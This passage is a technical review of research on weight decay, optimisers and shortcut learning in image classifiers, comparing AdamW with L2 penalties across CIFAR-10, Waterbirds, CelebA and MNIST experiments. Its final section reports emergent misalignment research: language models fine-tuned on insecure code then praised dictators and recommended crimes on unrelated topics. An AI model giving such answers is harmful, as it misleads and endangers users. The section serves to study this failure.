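The theory assumes that every network that fits the training data through the shortcut has a squared norm of at least V_sc, and that some network that uses the core feature has a squared norm of at most V_st, with V_sc larger than V_st. Training reaches the shortcut first. Weight decay then shrinks the squared norm by a fixed fraction per step, so the network leaves the shortcut after a delay of the order of

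(1/ηλ)·ln(V_sc/V_st)

This is the same law as for grokking. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and a tenfold ratio of squared norms, the law predicts about 23,000 steps, or 117 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 256. At λ = 0.01 it predicts 1,170 passes, far more than the 200 that Truong and Truong ran. They therefore expect the shortcut to survive weak decay but disappear under intermediate decay, and they expect a network under strong decay to learn too little to fit the data.

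They tested this with a six-layer convolutional network of about 288,000 weights and no normalisation layers. They trained it with AdamW at seven values of λ. They set ρ to 0.95, so 2,500 of the 50,000 training images were exceptions.

| λ | Squared norm | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | grows to 5,000–14,000 | 58–69% |
| 0.05 to 0.3 | peaks, then falls by up to 21.6% | 55–58% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | falls by 42–64% | 26–44% |

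The norms match the theory's predictions, but the accuracies don't. According to a figure caption in the paper, clean accuracy peaks at about 58% in the middle regime, but the text gives 58% as the top of the range for the middle regime and the bottom of the range for the weak regime. The networks that should have kept the shortcut recognised the objects at least as well as those that should have dropped it.

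The weak-decay networks also can't have learned the objects in the proposed way. Truong and Truong lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve from 0.001 to 0.00001. On that schedule, decay alone would remove about 4% of the squared norm over the whole run at λ = 0.001 and 33% at λ = 0.01, but the norm kept growing.

The drop in clean accuracy under strong decay fits the earlier calculations, in which a strong penalty favours a large and common shortcut. But a network that has learned very little would also score badly on clean images, so low clean accuracy could have either cause.

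The results are better for ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights. Truong and Truong trained it at three values of λ, with and without *batch normalisation*, which rescales each unit's input using its mean and spread over a batch of images.

| Clean accuracy | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no normalisation | 60.0% | 69.8% | 49.5% |
| ResNet-18, batch normalisation | 73.9% | 78.1% | 74.7% |

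Both rows peak at moderate decay. The first row is the paper's best evidence that moderate decay helps, since its gaps of 10 and 20 points are well above the seed-to-seed standard deviation of 2.3 points in the small network. The second row's gaps of 3 to 4 points are much closer to that noise. Decay can also raise accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which have no border, so even the 10-point gap may not come entirely from reduced use of the shortcut.

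### What clean accuracy measures

A network with high clean accuracy has learned the objects, but it may still use the border. In the bird example with 10 exceptions, the background outweighed the bird, so the model misclassified a new waterbird on land. The model would have classified the same bird correctly on a blank background, because nothing would have opposed the bird's small contribution.

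A second experiment held λ at 0.1 and varied the correlation. Truong and Truong also report a shortcut-reliance score for this experiment, apparently measured on a test set of plain grey images with borders.

| ρ | Exceptions in 50,000 images | Clean accuracy | Shortcut reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 78.2% | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 10,000 | 74.8% | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | 2,500 | 58.5% | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 10.2% | 1.0 |

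At ρ = 0.95 and λ = 0.1, in the middle of the regime where the network is supposed to stop using the border, its reliance on the border is still 0.7. The network uses both the object and the border, as the model used both features in most of the linear examples.

### Which solution has the larger norm?

Truong and Truong justify the assumption V_sc > V_st by arguing that a shortcut concentrates its predictive power in a few directions, which then need large weights, while core features spread theirs over many. A coloured border is an odd example of such concentration, because a four-pixel border covers 44% of a 32 × 32 image and is all one colour, so a network can detect it with a small weight on each pixel.

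A better reason to expect the shortcut to need a larger norm is that a network relying on the border still has to memorise the 2,500 exceptions. The number of exceptions falls as ρ rises, and at ρ = 1 there are none. Border and object then each fit every label, so this setting best matches the theory, in which two perfect fits compete. If the border solution had the larger norm, decay should push the network off it, but the network continued to rely completely on the border. Truong and Truong count this as a success because, they argue, a stronger shortcut widens the norm gap. But with fewer exceptions to memorise, the gap should narrow and eventually reverse. Their result is what one would expect if the border solution had the smaller norm. Alternatively, the run may have been too short. Decay alone could have reduced the squared norm about fiftyfold at this λ, so for that explanation to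 hold, the ratio of squared norms would have to be larger than about fifty.

The paper defines the shortcut solution as the one with the higher norm, but a few paragraphs later, in explaining why training reaches the shortcut first, it states that this solution has the *lower* norm "by the norm hierarchy assumption". A later passage on language models repeats the reversal. If V_sc is below V_st, the logarithm in the delay law is negative and the law no longer describes a delay. Sagawa and colleagues had proved this reversed order for their linear problems.

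The measurements do not settle the question either. Truong and Truong cite norm ratios of 3 to 37 as confirmation and attribute the 37 to CIFAR-10, but the only ratio of 37 in their results comes from CelebA. It compares a weakly decayed network, with a squared norm of 20,198 at λ = 0.001, with a strongly decayed one, with a squared norm of 546 at λ = 1.0. Both networks had nearly the same worst-group accuracy despite this difference in norm.

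For modular arithmetic, Truong and colleagues compared the norms of the two solutions within a single run. A comparable test on CIFAR-10 would be to train one network on the borders alone and another on the objects alone, bring both to the same loss, and compare their norms. Varma and colleagues did much the same for memorisation and the general rule.

### Shrinking at a fixed rate

The proof of the delay law sets the gradient of the training loss to zero, so only decay and noise change the weights. With cross-entropy loss the gradient never quite reaches zero, but Truong and Truong reply that approximately zero is enough. In the small network, though, shrinking the weights changes the outputs a great deal. The network has seven layers of weights and no biases except in the last, so, ignoring that bias, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the logits by c⁷. A 21.6% fall in the squared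 norm corresponds to cutting each weight by 11%, which would reduce the logits to 43% of their size. The loss would rise, and its gradient would push the weights back up.

At λ = 0.3, if the norm peaked halfway through training, decay alone would remove 89% of the squared norm by the end, and more if the peak came earlier. The measured fall was 21.6%. The gradient must therefore have been cancelling a large part of the decay for much of that time, so the norm did not fall at the rate ηλ.

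Uniform shrinking also can't turn one solution into another. Halving all the weights of a border-reading network of this kind shrinks its logits but keeps their order, so its answers stay the same (again ignoring the last bias). A network's answers can change only if its weights change direction, and this requires the loss gradient. Boursier and colleagues' theorem on slow drift accounts for that gradient, but the norm-hierarchy proof only gives the time at which the norm reaches V_st. By assumption, no shortcut solution has a norm that small, but a network can reach that norm by ceasing to fit the data, without having learned the objects.

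The matching lower bound has a similar gap, because it assumes that no step shrinks the squared norm by more than a constant times ηλ. This rules out gradient steps that themselves shrink the weights.

Given this, it isn't surprising that the delay failed to scale as 1/λ on CIFAR-10. Truong and Truong report a correlation of −0.43 and accept that the prediction fails there. On modular arithmetic, the same law had fitted with an R² of 0.97. They attribute the difference to *clean norm separation*, which requires a quantity that equals 1 on shortcut solutions and 0 on core solutions, follows the norm, and drops sharply during training. But a sharp drop is most of what the theory was supposed to predict. A dataset without one automatically fails the condition, so the condition can describe where the law worked but is little help in predicting where it will work.

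### Layers and their norms

Truong and Truong also argue that the transition starts at the output layer and moves back towards the input, because the output layer carries most of the shortcut. In the small network at λ = 0.1, the squared norm fell 45% from its peak in the output layer and 31% in the first layer. The ratio of the output layer's norm to the first layer's also fell, which they treat as the sign of a transition.

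On CelebA the same ratio rose with stronger decay, from 0.65 to 2.33, and they also count that as confirmation. But if the output layer loses norm faster under strong decay, its share of the norm should fall.

The results also conflict on the total norm of the small network at λ = 0.1. In one figure it grows throughout training, by 73%, but in the architecture comparison it peaks around epoch 50 to 60 and then declines.

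### Waterbirds and CelebA

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was between 7.2% and 9.3% at all six values of λ from 0.0001 to 1.0. The squared norm at the end of training fell from 937 to 276 as λ increased, so decay was acting on the weights. Truong and Truong attribute the failure to a separation score of about zero, meaning that backgrounds influence every layer of the network, from colours up to whole scenes, so no layer can be freed of them.

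A simpler explanation is that the small network never learned enough about birds for weight decay to shift it towards a core solution. It started from random weights and trained on 4,795 photographs, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet50 was pretrained and reached 60.0% accuracy in the worst group with ordinary training.

They also found no clear middle regime at λ = 0.1 and suggest that larger images and richer backgrounds slow the contraction. But the Waterbirds runs had about 7,500 steps, compared with about 39,200 on CIFAR-10, and fewer steps alone would make the effect of the same λ much weaker.

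The CelebA task was to detect smiles, with blond hair as the shortcut, instead of the hair-colour task from earlier sections.

| λ | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90.9% | 89.1% | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 88.0% | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 90.2% | 87.0% | 3.2 |

Under the weakest decay, the worst group was within 2 points of the average, so there was little shortcut to remove. The gap widened slightly as decay increased. With two seeds per setting, this trend may be noise, but it doesn't support the idea that decay helps. Truong and Truong list the decline in results with stronger decay as a confirmed prediction, although their three regimes would put the best result at intermediate decay.

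### Why the norm means little under batch normalisation

Most image networks have normalisation layers, and there the weight norm stops measuring what a solution costs. Batch normalisation takes a unit's weighted sum w·x, subtracts the mean of that sum over the batch, and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling w doubles all three quantities, and the factor of two cancels. So for any α above zero

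L(αw) = L(w)

and the penalised loss at αw is L(w) + (λ/2)α²‖w‖². As van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, pointed out, the network can make this penalty as small as it likes without changing its function. The smallest norm with which the border fits the data is then practically zero for these weights, and so is the smallest norm for the object. Comparing them gives no preference.

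Weight decay still limits the network's answers only through the parameters after the last normalising step, because the size of the earlier weights doesn't affect those answers. In the ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the output layer holds about 5,000 of the 11.2 million weights, so almost all of the network's total norm comes from the earlier weights.

Decay still matters, because it changes how fast the weights turn. Since rescaling w leaves the loss alone, the gradient is at right angles to w, and it is inversely proportional to ‖w‖. A step of plain gradient descent then turns the direction of w by an amount proportional to

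η/‖w‖²

This is the *effective learning rate*, and halving the weights quadruples it. Adam corrects for the size of the gradient, so with Adam the effective rate is η/‖w‖, and halving the weights only doubles it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, tested whether this accounts for the benefits of decay. In a ResNet32 with batch normalisation, most of the gain in accuracy came from decay on the convolutional layers, where it can't restrict the function, and decay on the output layer hardly mattered. They then trained a network without decay but, after every epoch, rescaled each convolutional layer to the norm it had in a run with decay. This copies only the effective learning rate, and it closed almost the entire gap in test accuracy.

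Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, give an exact rule for how the effective rate changes from step to step. For gradient descent with decay, define Φ = η/(a‖w‖²) with a = 1 − ηλ, and let ḡ be the gradient after rescaling w to norm 1. Then

Φ_next = B·Φ/(1 + Φ²‖ḡ‖²), where B = (η_next/η)/(a·a_next)

At a constant learning rate, B is slightly above 1, so decay raises the effective rate, while the denominator lowers it because each gradient step lengthens w. A falling learning rate lowers B, and once B is below 1, the effective rate can only fall.

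The same conclusion may hold more loosely without normalisation layers. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with the same decay but different initial learning rates, then lowered all the rates to the same value halfway through. The networks ended with the same norm and training loss but different test errors. They argue that decay stops the norm from growing, which keeps the loss from shrinking towards zero. This preserves the random noise in the gradients, which steers training towards better solutions. They say this explanation doesn't depend on scale invariance.

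### A peak in the norm without a shortcut

Truong and Truong treat a norm that rises and then falls as the signature of a network leaving its shortcut, and recommend choosing λ so that this happens. But the norm would trace that curve with no shortcut in the data. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, treat training as a random walk. Under AdamW each weight moves by about η per step, which adds η²C to the squared norm of C weights, while decay removes 2ηλ‖w‖². The two balance at

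‖w‖² = ηC/(2λ)

For the ResNet-18, with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, this is about 56,000, and for the small network it is about 1,400. Truong and Truong measured peaks of 43,690 and 2,222, respectively.

The balance point falls as the learning rate falls, and their schedule lowers the learning rate throughout training. They give the ResNet batch size as 128 to 256. With batches of 256, calculating growth and decay step by step through the cosine schedule gives a peak of about 45,000 near epoch 58 and then a fall of 40%. With batches of 128, the peak comes near epoch 40 and the fall is 62%. In the experiments, the norm peaked at epoch 50 to 60 and then fell by 66% with batch normalisation. The random walk is a crude model of training that contains no borders, objects or labels, but it comes close to the observed curve.

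It also explains the weak regime. At λ = 0.01 the norm needs about 50,000 steps at the full learning rate to get most of the way to its balance point. The whole run is shorter than that, so the norm is still growing when training ends. A rising norm therefore shows that ηλ was small for the length of the run, not that the network kept a shortcut. In the small network, the runs with rising norms had the best clean accuracy.

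### Batch and group normalisation compared

If decay acts through the effective learning rate, the batch-normalised sweep was in effect a sweep over learning rates. In the balance Kosson and colleagues describe, weights turn at each step by an amount proportional to √(ηλ), so each tenfold increase in λ multiplies that amount by about 3.2. Accuracy often peaks at an intermediate learning rate, with or without a shortcut.

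The results at λ = 1.0 support this reading. The squared norm of the batch-normalised network fell by 97%, yet its clean accuracy was 74.7%, slightly higher than at λ = 0.01. The network without normalisation lost 20 points of clean accuracy between λ = 0.1 and 1.0. Shrinking the weights weakens the outputs only in the network without normalisation.

A higher effective learning rate could also reduce reliance on the border. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that larger learning rates made networks more robust to shortcuts on a range of datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. On coloured digits, the choice of learning rate changed a ResNet18's accuracy on data without the correlation by about 23 points. They attribute the robustness to confident mistakes on the few examples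 where the shortcut fails. At a large learning rate, the logits grow quickly while the network still follows the shortcut, so these examples have a high loss and come to dominate the gradient.

On two datasets of digits, Barsbey and colleagues found that the losses on majority and minority examples were further apart at large learning rates than at small ones, which differs from Puli and colleagues' suggestion that large learning rates even out the margins. Neither group tested whether weight decay in a normalised network has the same effect as a larger learning rate. It might not, because decay also restrains the output layer and so limits the growth of the logits.

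Too much decay causes a different problem in normalised networks. *Weight-norm Criticality* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) shows that the curvature of the loss along their weights grows as 1/‖w‖², so halving the norm quadruples the curvature. Past a critical point, the steps overshoot and the training loss jumps. The paper reports such spikes under strong decay in a ResNet-50 and a 187-million-weight transformer, but not in small digit classifiers without normalisation. Strong decay can thus make outputs vanish in networks without normalisation and make training steps unstable in networks with it. These two failures have unrelated causes, but the norm-hierarchy theory puts both in a single regime.

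Truong and Truong argue that batch normalisation has an 8.3-point advantage at λ = 0.1 because dividing by a channel's standard deviation strengthens decay on the channels that vary most, which carry the shortcut. However, AdamW shrinks every weight by the same factor whatever its channel's variance, and the normalisation then cancels the shrinkage. Some of the advantage may also be unrelated to the borders. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that batch normalisation added 3.1 points to a ResNet32 and 4.6 to a VGG16 on ordinary CIFAR-10, when they trained both with Adam and decoupled decay.

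The most awkward result comes from *group normalisation*, which computes the mean and spread over a group of channels within a single image instead of over a batch. A ResNet-18 with group normalisation reached only 50.5% at λ = 0.1, 19 points below the network with no normalisation. Yet its squared norm fell by 67%, almost exactly as much as with batch normalisation. Truong and Truong conclude that a falling norm is necessary for the transition but not sufficient. Their weak-decay runs suggest it isn't necessary either, since the batch-normalised network at λ = 0.01 reached 73.9% while its norm fell by only 4%.

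The norms match because both networks have the same number of weights and the same schedule. Decay scales all the weights in a group together, so group normalisation cancels this scaling too. The random-walk calculation therefore gives the same curve for both networks, whatever they have learned.

The difference in accuracy could come from how the networks normalise test images without borders. After training, batch normalisation uses fixed averages, so removing the border doesn't change how the network rescales the rest of the image. Group normalisation recomputes its averages for each image, and in training nearly half of every image was a solid colour. Removing the border shifts those averages, and the network may misclassify an object it had learned to recognise. Testing both networks on images whose borders have the wrong colour would separate this effect from reliance on the shortcut.

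## A shortcut spread over few or many inputs: AdamW against the L2 penalty

In most of the calculations so far, the preferred solution had the smaller sum of squared weights. That is the right measure for an L2 penalty, but AdamW limits the size of each weight separately. Under AdamW, a coloured patch in the corner of an image and a faint tint over the whole image can therefore have very different effects, even if both carry the same total signal.

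### A limit on each weight

With plain SGD, decoupled decay and an L2 penalty are the same algorithm, as *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) notes, but with Adam they differ. If the gradient of one weight keeps the same sign for a long time, Adam's step approaches the learning rate η, however small the gradient is. AdamW's decay removes ηλ|w| per step, so the two cancel at |w| = 1/λ. But under an L2 penalty, a gradient a hundred times smaller gives a weight a hundred times smaller.

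Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove a general version of this. If AdamW converges, it ends at a stationary point of the training loss under the constraint that every weight lies between −1/λ and 1/λ. At such a point, any weight whose gradient isn't zero is at one of these two limits, whichever lies in the direction that lowers the loss. If the loss is convex, no other point within the limits has a lower loss.

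The proof treats AdamW as a smoothed form of *sign descent*, which moves every weight by η against the sign of its gradient. With decay, the update is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η·sign(∇L(w)) = (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ·c

where c = −sign(∇L(w))/λ is a corner of the box. Each step moves the weights a fraction ηλ of the way towards the corner that the current gradient favours. This is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for minimising a function inside a bounded region. Other optimisers have regions of other shapes. With Muon, a newer optimiser that gives all directions of a weight matrix's update the same strength, decoupled decay limits the matrix's largest singular value (its *spectral norm*), the subject of *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025).

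The theorem assumes a smooth loss, gradients computed on the whole training set, and learning rates that never increase but have an infinite sum. It also requires β₁ ≤ β₂, where β₁ and β₂ set how long Adam averages the gradients and their squares. Even then, the weights may stay outside the box for a long time unless β₁ and β₂ are nearly equal or ηλ is well below 1 − β₂. Xie and Li trained a small transformer with the default β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, which are not close enough, and with ηλ too large to meet the other condition. Its largest weight exceeded 1/λ.

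Noisy gradients weaken the result in the other direction. Adam divides its steps by a running estimate of gradient size that includes the noise, so the steps shrink and the weights may never get near the edge of the box. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that the preference for a box can vanish in linear classifiers trained without decay. Full-batch Adam converges to the classifier with the largest margin for a given limit on the largest weight. Adam with one example per step instead converges to the ordinary L2 max-margin classifier on datasets where all the inputs of an example have the same absolute value.

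### Why spreading matters in a box

Take a shortcut of length 1 spread evenly over k inputs, so that each input carries 1/√k of it. A hidden unit's *alignment* with the shortcut is the sum of its weights on those inputs, divided by √k. If every weight lies between −B and B, the largest possible alignment is

kB/√k = B√k

In a box, the largest alignment is 2B for 4 inputs and 14B for 196. If the limit is instead on the sum of squares, the weights lie in a ball of radius R, and the largest alignment is R for any k because spreading the shortcut only changes its direction. The ball also makes the two features compete, since weight on the shortcut leaves less for the core feature, whereas features on separate inputs don't compete this way in a box.

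Ortega (2026), in *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, works out the consequence for a linear model with squared loss. The core feature covers four inputs and has mean 1 and variance 0.1. The shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time. All three solutions below have the same training loss.

| Constraint | Inputs carrying the shortcut | Core alignment | Shortcut alignment | Accuracy with the shortcut reversed |
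|---|---|---|---|---|
| ball | any number | 0.489 | 0.273 | 91.9% |
| box | 1 | 0.501 | 0.251 | 94.3% |
| box | 4 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 50.0% |

In the box, both features reach their maximum alignment, so the balance between them depends only on how widely each is spread.

The size of the shortcut matters too. Suppose it is α times as long as the core feature and agrees with the label with probability p, and the two features cover kₛ and k꜀ separate inputs. Under a very tight constraint, the shortcut's contribution to the output, divided by the core feature's, is

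- α²(2p − 1) in a ball
- α√(kₛ/k꜀) in a box

The ratio for the ball is the same as under very strong decay in the four-point problem. In a box, the size of the gradient doesn't matter, so α enters the ratio only once, through the input. A tight box therefore makes the model rely less on strong, concentrated shortcuts and more on weak, spread-out ones. The same two ratios describe the first step of training from weights near zero without decay, because SGD's first step follows the gradient and Adam's follows its sign.

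*Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization* (2021) found a related asymmetry for memorisation. The core feature occupied one input and each example's noise occupied many, so Adam fitted the noise faster. Weight decay could not then remove the noise the network had fitted early in training.

### The same shortcut on 4 and 196 inputs

Ortega tested the effect on MNIST digits, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. The task was to tell 0 from 1 and 2, with 3,000 training and 1,960 test images. A separate block of 196 inputs carried a shortcut of length 2.5, whose sign agreed with the label on 95% of training images. The shortcut occupied either 4 of these inputs or all 196. The network had 64 ReLU units with fixed output weights and was trained for 1,500 steps in batches of 64.

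The same λ has different effects in different optimisers, so Ortega compared the optimisers at equal training loss. For each optimiser and each of ten random seeds, he trained networks with a range of λ values and interpolated the results at a loss of 0.10. The best model that used only the shortcut would have a loss of about 0.20, so a network at 0.10 must also use the digits.

| Training method | Reversed, 4 inputs | Reversed, 196 inputs | Removed, 4 inputs | Removed, 196 inputs |
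|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with L2 penalty | 46.9% | 46.9% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| AdamW | 76.8% | 24.0% | 98.3% | 94.3% |
| Adam with L2 penalty | 46.4% | 50.6% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| SGD kept in a ball | 47.1% | 47.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| SGD kept in a box | 76.4% | 20.8% | 98.0% | 93.6% |

With the shortcut reversed at test time, AdamW was 29.9 points more accurate than SGD with L2 when the shortcut was concentrated in 4 inputs, and 22.9 points less accurate when it was spread over 196. SGD with L2 made the same 3,920 test predictions in both cases. It has to, because spreading the shortcut is equivalent to a change of coordinates, and if the starting weights are changed to match, every later step of SGD with L2 changes in the same way.

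The columns for the removed shortcut confirm a concern about the coloured-border experiments. A network can recognise 98% of the digits without the shortcut and still get more than half wrong when the shortcut points to the wrong answer.

Neither kind of decay removed the shortcut. As the L2 penalty grew stronger, SGD relied on the shortcut more and its reversed accuracy fell well below 50%, as in the exact examples where strong decay favoured the shortcut. AdamW's decay also lowered reversed accuracy, from 96.2% without decay to 75.0% at λ = 20 with 4 inputs, and from 95.7% to 31.9% with 196. AdamW did better on the concentrated shortcut only in the sense that its decay did less damage than an L2 penalty at the same training loss.

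### Testing the box explanation

AdamW differs from SGD with L2 in more than the shape of its constraint. To isolate the shape, Ortega trained networks with plain SGD without decay and adjusted the weights after every step. One version scaled all the weights down to fit inside a ball, and the other clipped each weight to fit inside a box. The two otherwise identical versions reproduced both the advantage and the disadvantage almost exactly.

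Adam showed a large reversal with decoupled decay but no clear reversal with an ordinary L2 penalty. The gap between Adam with L2 and SGD with L2 changed by 4.2 points from one form of the shortcut to the other, with a 95% interval from −6.3 to 14.8. Adam with L2 rescales the gradient of the penalised loss, which doesn't change where that gradient is zero, so it has the same stationary points as SGD with L2.

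The next table shows how the gaps in reversed accuracy change, in percentage points, as the shortcut spreads.

| Inputs carrying the shortcut | AdamW minus SGD with L2 | Box minus ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +46.4 | +47.5 |
| 4 | +29.9 | +29.3 |
| 9 | +12.0 | +1.8 |
| 16 | +1.5 | −11.7 |
| 25 | −4.2 | −18.3 |
| 64 | −12.5 | −24.3 |
| 196 | −22.9 | −26.3 |

The digits are about as spread out as a shortcut on 69 inputs, but the gap between box and ball changes sign at far fewer inputs. Alignment explains this better. Under the L2 penalty, the units' average alignment with the shortcut was 0.084 however many inputs carried it. At 4 inputs, the box limited alignment to about 0.063, and the units nearly reached this limit. With the radius B at its 4-input value of about 0.03, the limit B√k passes 0.084 at about 8 inputs, close to where the gap disappears. At 196 inputs, the alignment in the box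 had grown to 0.148. Ortega describes this as an association, not a measured mechanism, because the average doesn't account for which units are active on a given image.

AdamW fits the box picture less closely. At 4 inputs, its average alignment was 57% of the nominal limit, and none of its weights on the shortcut came within 10% of 1/λ. The conditions of the theorem don't hold here either, because the runs used small batches and, at λ = 20, ηλ is 0.02, twenty times 1 − β₂. In 111 of 1,800 runs with decay, some weight ended outside the nominal box, by up to 26%.

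Random rotations of the inputs supported the box explanation only in part. Rotating only the shortcut's inputs spread the shortcut out and put AdamW about 19 points behind, close to what we would expect from the table above for that degree of spread. Rotating only the digit's inputs spread the digit out and raised AdamW's lead on the four-input shortcut from 30 to about 44 points. When Ortega rotated all the inputs together, the difference between box and ball disappeared, but AdamW still led SGD with L2 by 6 to 8 points. Something other than the box must account for that lead, though the result comes from only five rotations.

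### Stronger and less reliable shortcuts

The reversal held for three new selections of digits, with trainable output weights, and with sign descent in place of AdamW. It depended much more on the shortcut than on these changes.

| Shortcut length | Agreement with the label | Training loss | AdamW's lead, 4 inputs | AdamW's lead, 196 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 95% | 0.10 | +13.0 | −44.9 |
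| 2.5 | 95% | 0.10 | +29.9 | −22.9 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.10 | +29.8 | +1.8 |
| 2.5 | 90% | 0.10 | +2.3 | −8.8 |
| 2.5 | 90% | 0.16 | +12.2 | −35.8 |
| 2.5 | 80% | 0.10 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| 2.5 | 80% | 0.25 | +0.4 | −36.3 |

AdamW's disadvantage on the spread-out shortcut disappears when the shortcut is twice as long. The direction of this change matches the ratios for tight constraints, where doubling the shortcut's length multiplies its relative contribution by four in a ball but only by two in a box.

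The gaps also shrink when the shortcut is less reliable, because it then does little to help a network reach a loss of 0.10. At 90% agreement, the shortcut alone gives a loss of about 0.33. When Ortega compared networks at half the loss of a shortcut-only model, the disadvantage at 196 inputs returned for both 90% and 80% agreement, but the advantage at 4 inputs returned only for 90%. With a shortcut unrelated to the label, every method scored above 97%.

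### Adam and SGD without strong decay

Before these experiments, the main evidence favoured Adam. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained a two-layer network on the same digit task, with a 2 × 2 corner patch that was red for 0 and green for 1 and 2. When the colours were swapped at test time, accuracy was 66.6% for SGD and 86% for Adam. Ortega repeated the test without decay and got 66.2% for SGD and 90.2% for Adam. A corner patch is a strong, concentrated shortcut, which is the case where the ratios above favour Adam.

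Their results on the standard datasets are more mixed. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over four runs.

| Dataset | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments | 43.7% | 69.6% |

The differences on the two image datasets are smaller than the variation between runs. On these datasets, Vasudeva and colleagues tried four combinations of learning rate and weight decay for Adam but used fixed settings for SGD. On Waterbirds, the final decay strength was 0.0001 for SGD and 0.000001 for Adam. The language experiments used no weight decay and showed large gaps between the optimisers, but SGD isn't the usual optimiser for BERT and may have trained it poorly in general. Adam's advantage was clearer on images that joined a photograph of a car or truck to a digit, which served as the shortcut. Worst-group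 accuracy was 14.2% for Adam and 0.8% for SGD. After the last layer was retrained on balanced data, it was 84.7% for Adam and 71.0% for SGD.

Vasudeva and colleagues explain the difference with a two-input problem in which the best boundary between the classes is bent. Gradient descent learns a straight boundary that uses only one input. Sign descent takes steps of equal size for both inputs and learns a bent boundary closer to the best one. However, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, show that this advantage depends on the coordinates. When they rotated the data by less than 6 degrees, gradient descent's boundary rotated with the data, but Adam learned a straight boundary that was worse than gradient descent's.

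Adam doesn't always rely less than SGD on a shortcut, even when the shortcut is confined to one pixel. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added a pixel to each MNIST image at a position that depended on the digit, and trained a small convolutional network. SGD relied on the pixel less than Adam or Muon when the pixel was faint, but more when it was bright. The order changed in the same way when only 95% or 90% of the training images had the pixel. They attribute this to SGD learning the stronger feature first, whereas Muon learns all features at the same rate. The ratios for the first step of training are consistent with these results, since a faint pixel produces a small gradient, which Adam scales up but SGD follows only weakly.

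In Ortega's task, by contrast, spreading the shortcut made almost no difference to Adam without decay, so the effect of the coordinates came mainly from the decay.

### From 64 units to deep networks

A small network is enough to show that the number of inputs a shortcut is spread over can decide which method relies on it less. SGD with L2 is an exact control because its results can't depend on the spread. But the experiment doesn't predict how AdamW will treat a particular shortcut in a photograph, because the digit and the shortcut occupied separate inputs, while real objects and backgrounds overlap.

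Deep networks also recode their inputs at every layer. A patch on four pixels may affect hundreds of units in the next layer, and the box limits the weights on those units too. The number of pixels in a shortcut therefore poorly predicts how AdamW will affect it. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that the layers in which networks encode shortcuts vary a lot between datasets and architectures, so a rule from one network may not apply to another.

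The strength of decay also differs. At λ = 20, the walls of the nominal box are at ±0.05. In the ResNet-18 experiments with coloured borders, λ = 0.1 would put them at ±10, while the random-walk estimate gives a typical weight of about 0.07. Weights that far inside the box could still depend on how a shortcut is spread, as AdamW's did on MNIST without reaching the walls, but the theorem about the box doesn't predict how.

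Normalisation layers weaken the box argument further. The gradient of a group of weights just before such a layer is at right angles to the weights. But at Xie and Li's stationary points, every weight with a nonzero gradient is at a wall, and its gradient pushes it outwards. Any such weight would give the group's gradient a component along the weights. These two conditions are compatible only if the gradient of the whole group is zero. The box therefore favours neither the shortcut nor the core feature for these weights, although decay still changes their effective learning rate.

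## Language models fine-tuned on bad advice

A pretrained language model already represents many concepts, so fine-tuning can fit new data by strengthening one of them. This can lead to *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow field also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by training models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the measured rate depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

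Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) ask in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* why models generalise so broadly. If the training data contain only medical questions, a model can fit the bad answers either by giving bad advice about medicine only or by being harmful on every subject. Two solutions also fit the data in the coloured-border case when there were no exceptions.

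The general solution isn't a shortcut in the sense used so far, though, because it doesn't rely on a spurious cue in the input. It ignores the topic of the question, which the narrow solution has to use.

### Training the narrow solution

Ordinary fine-tuning produces the general solution. A forum post by the same group, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes how they obtained the narrow one. They created parallel questions and answers in other fields, such as finance, and minimised

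L_medical + β·KL

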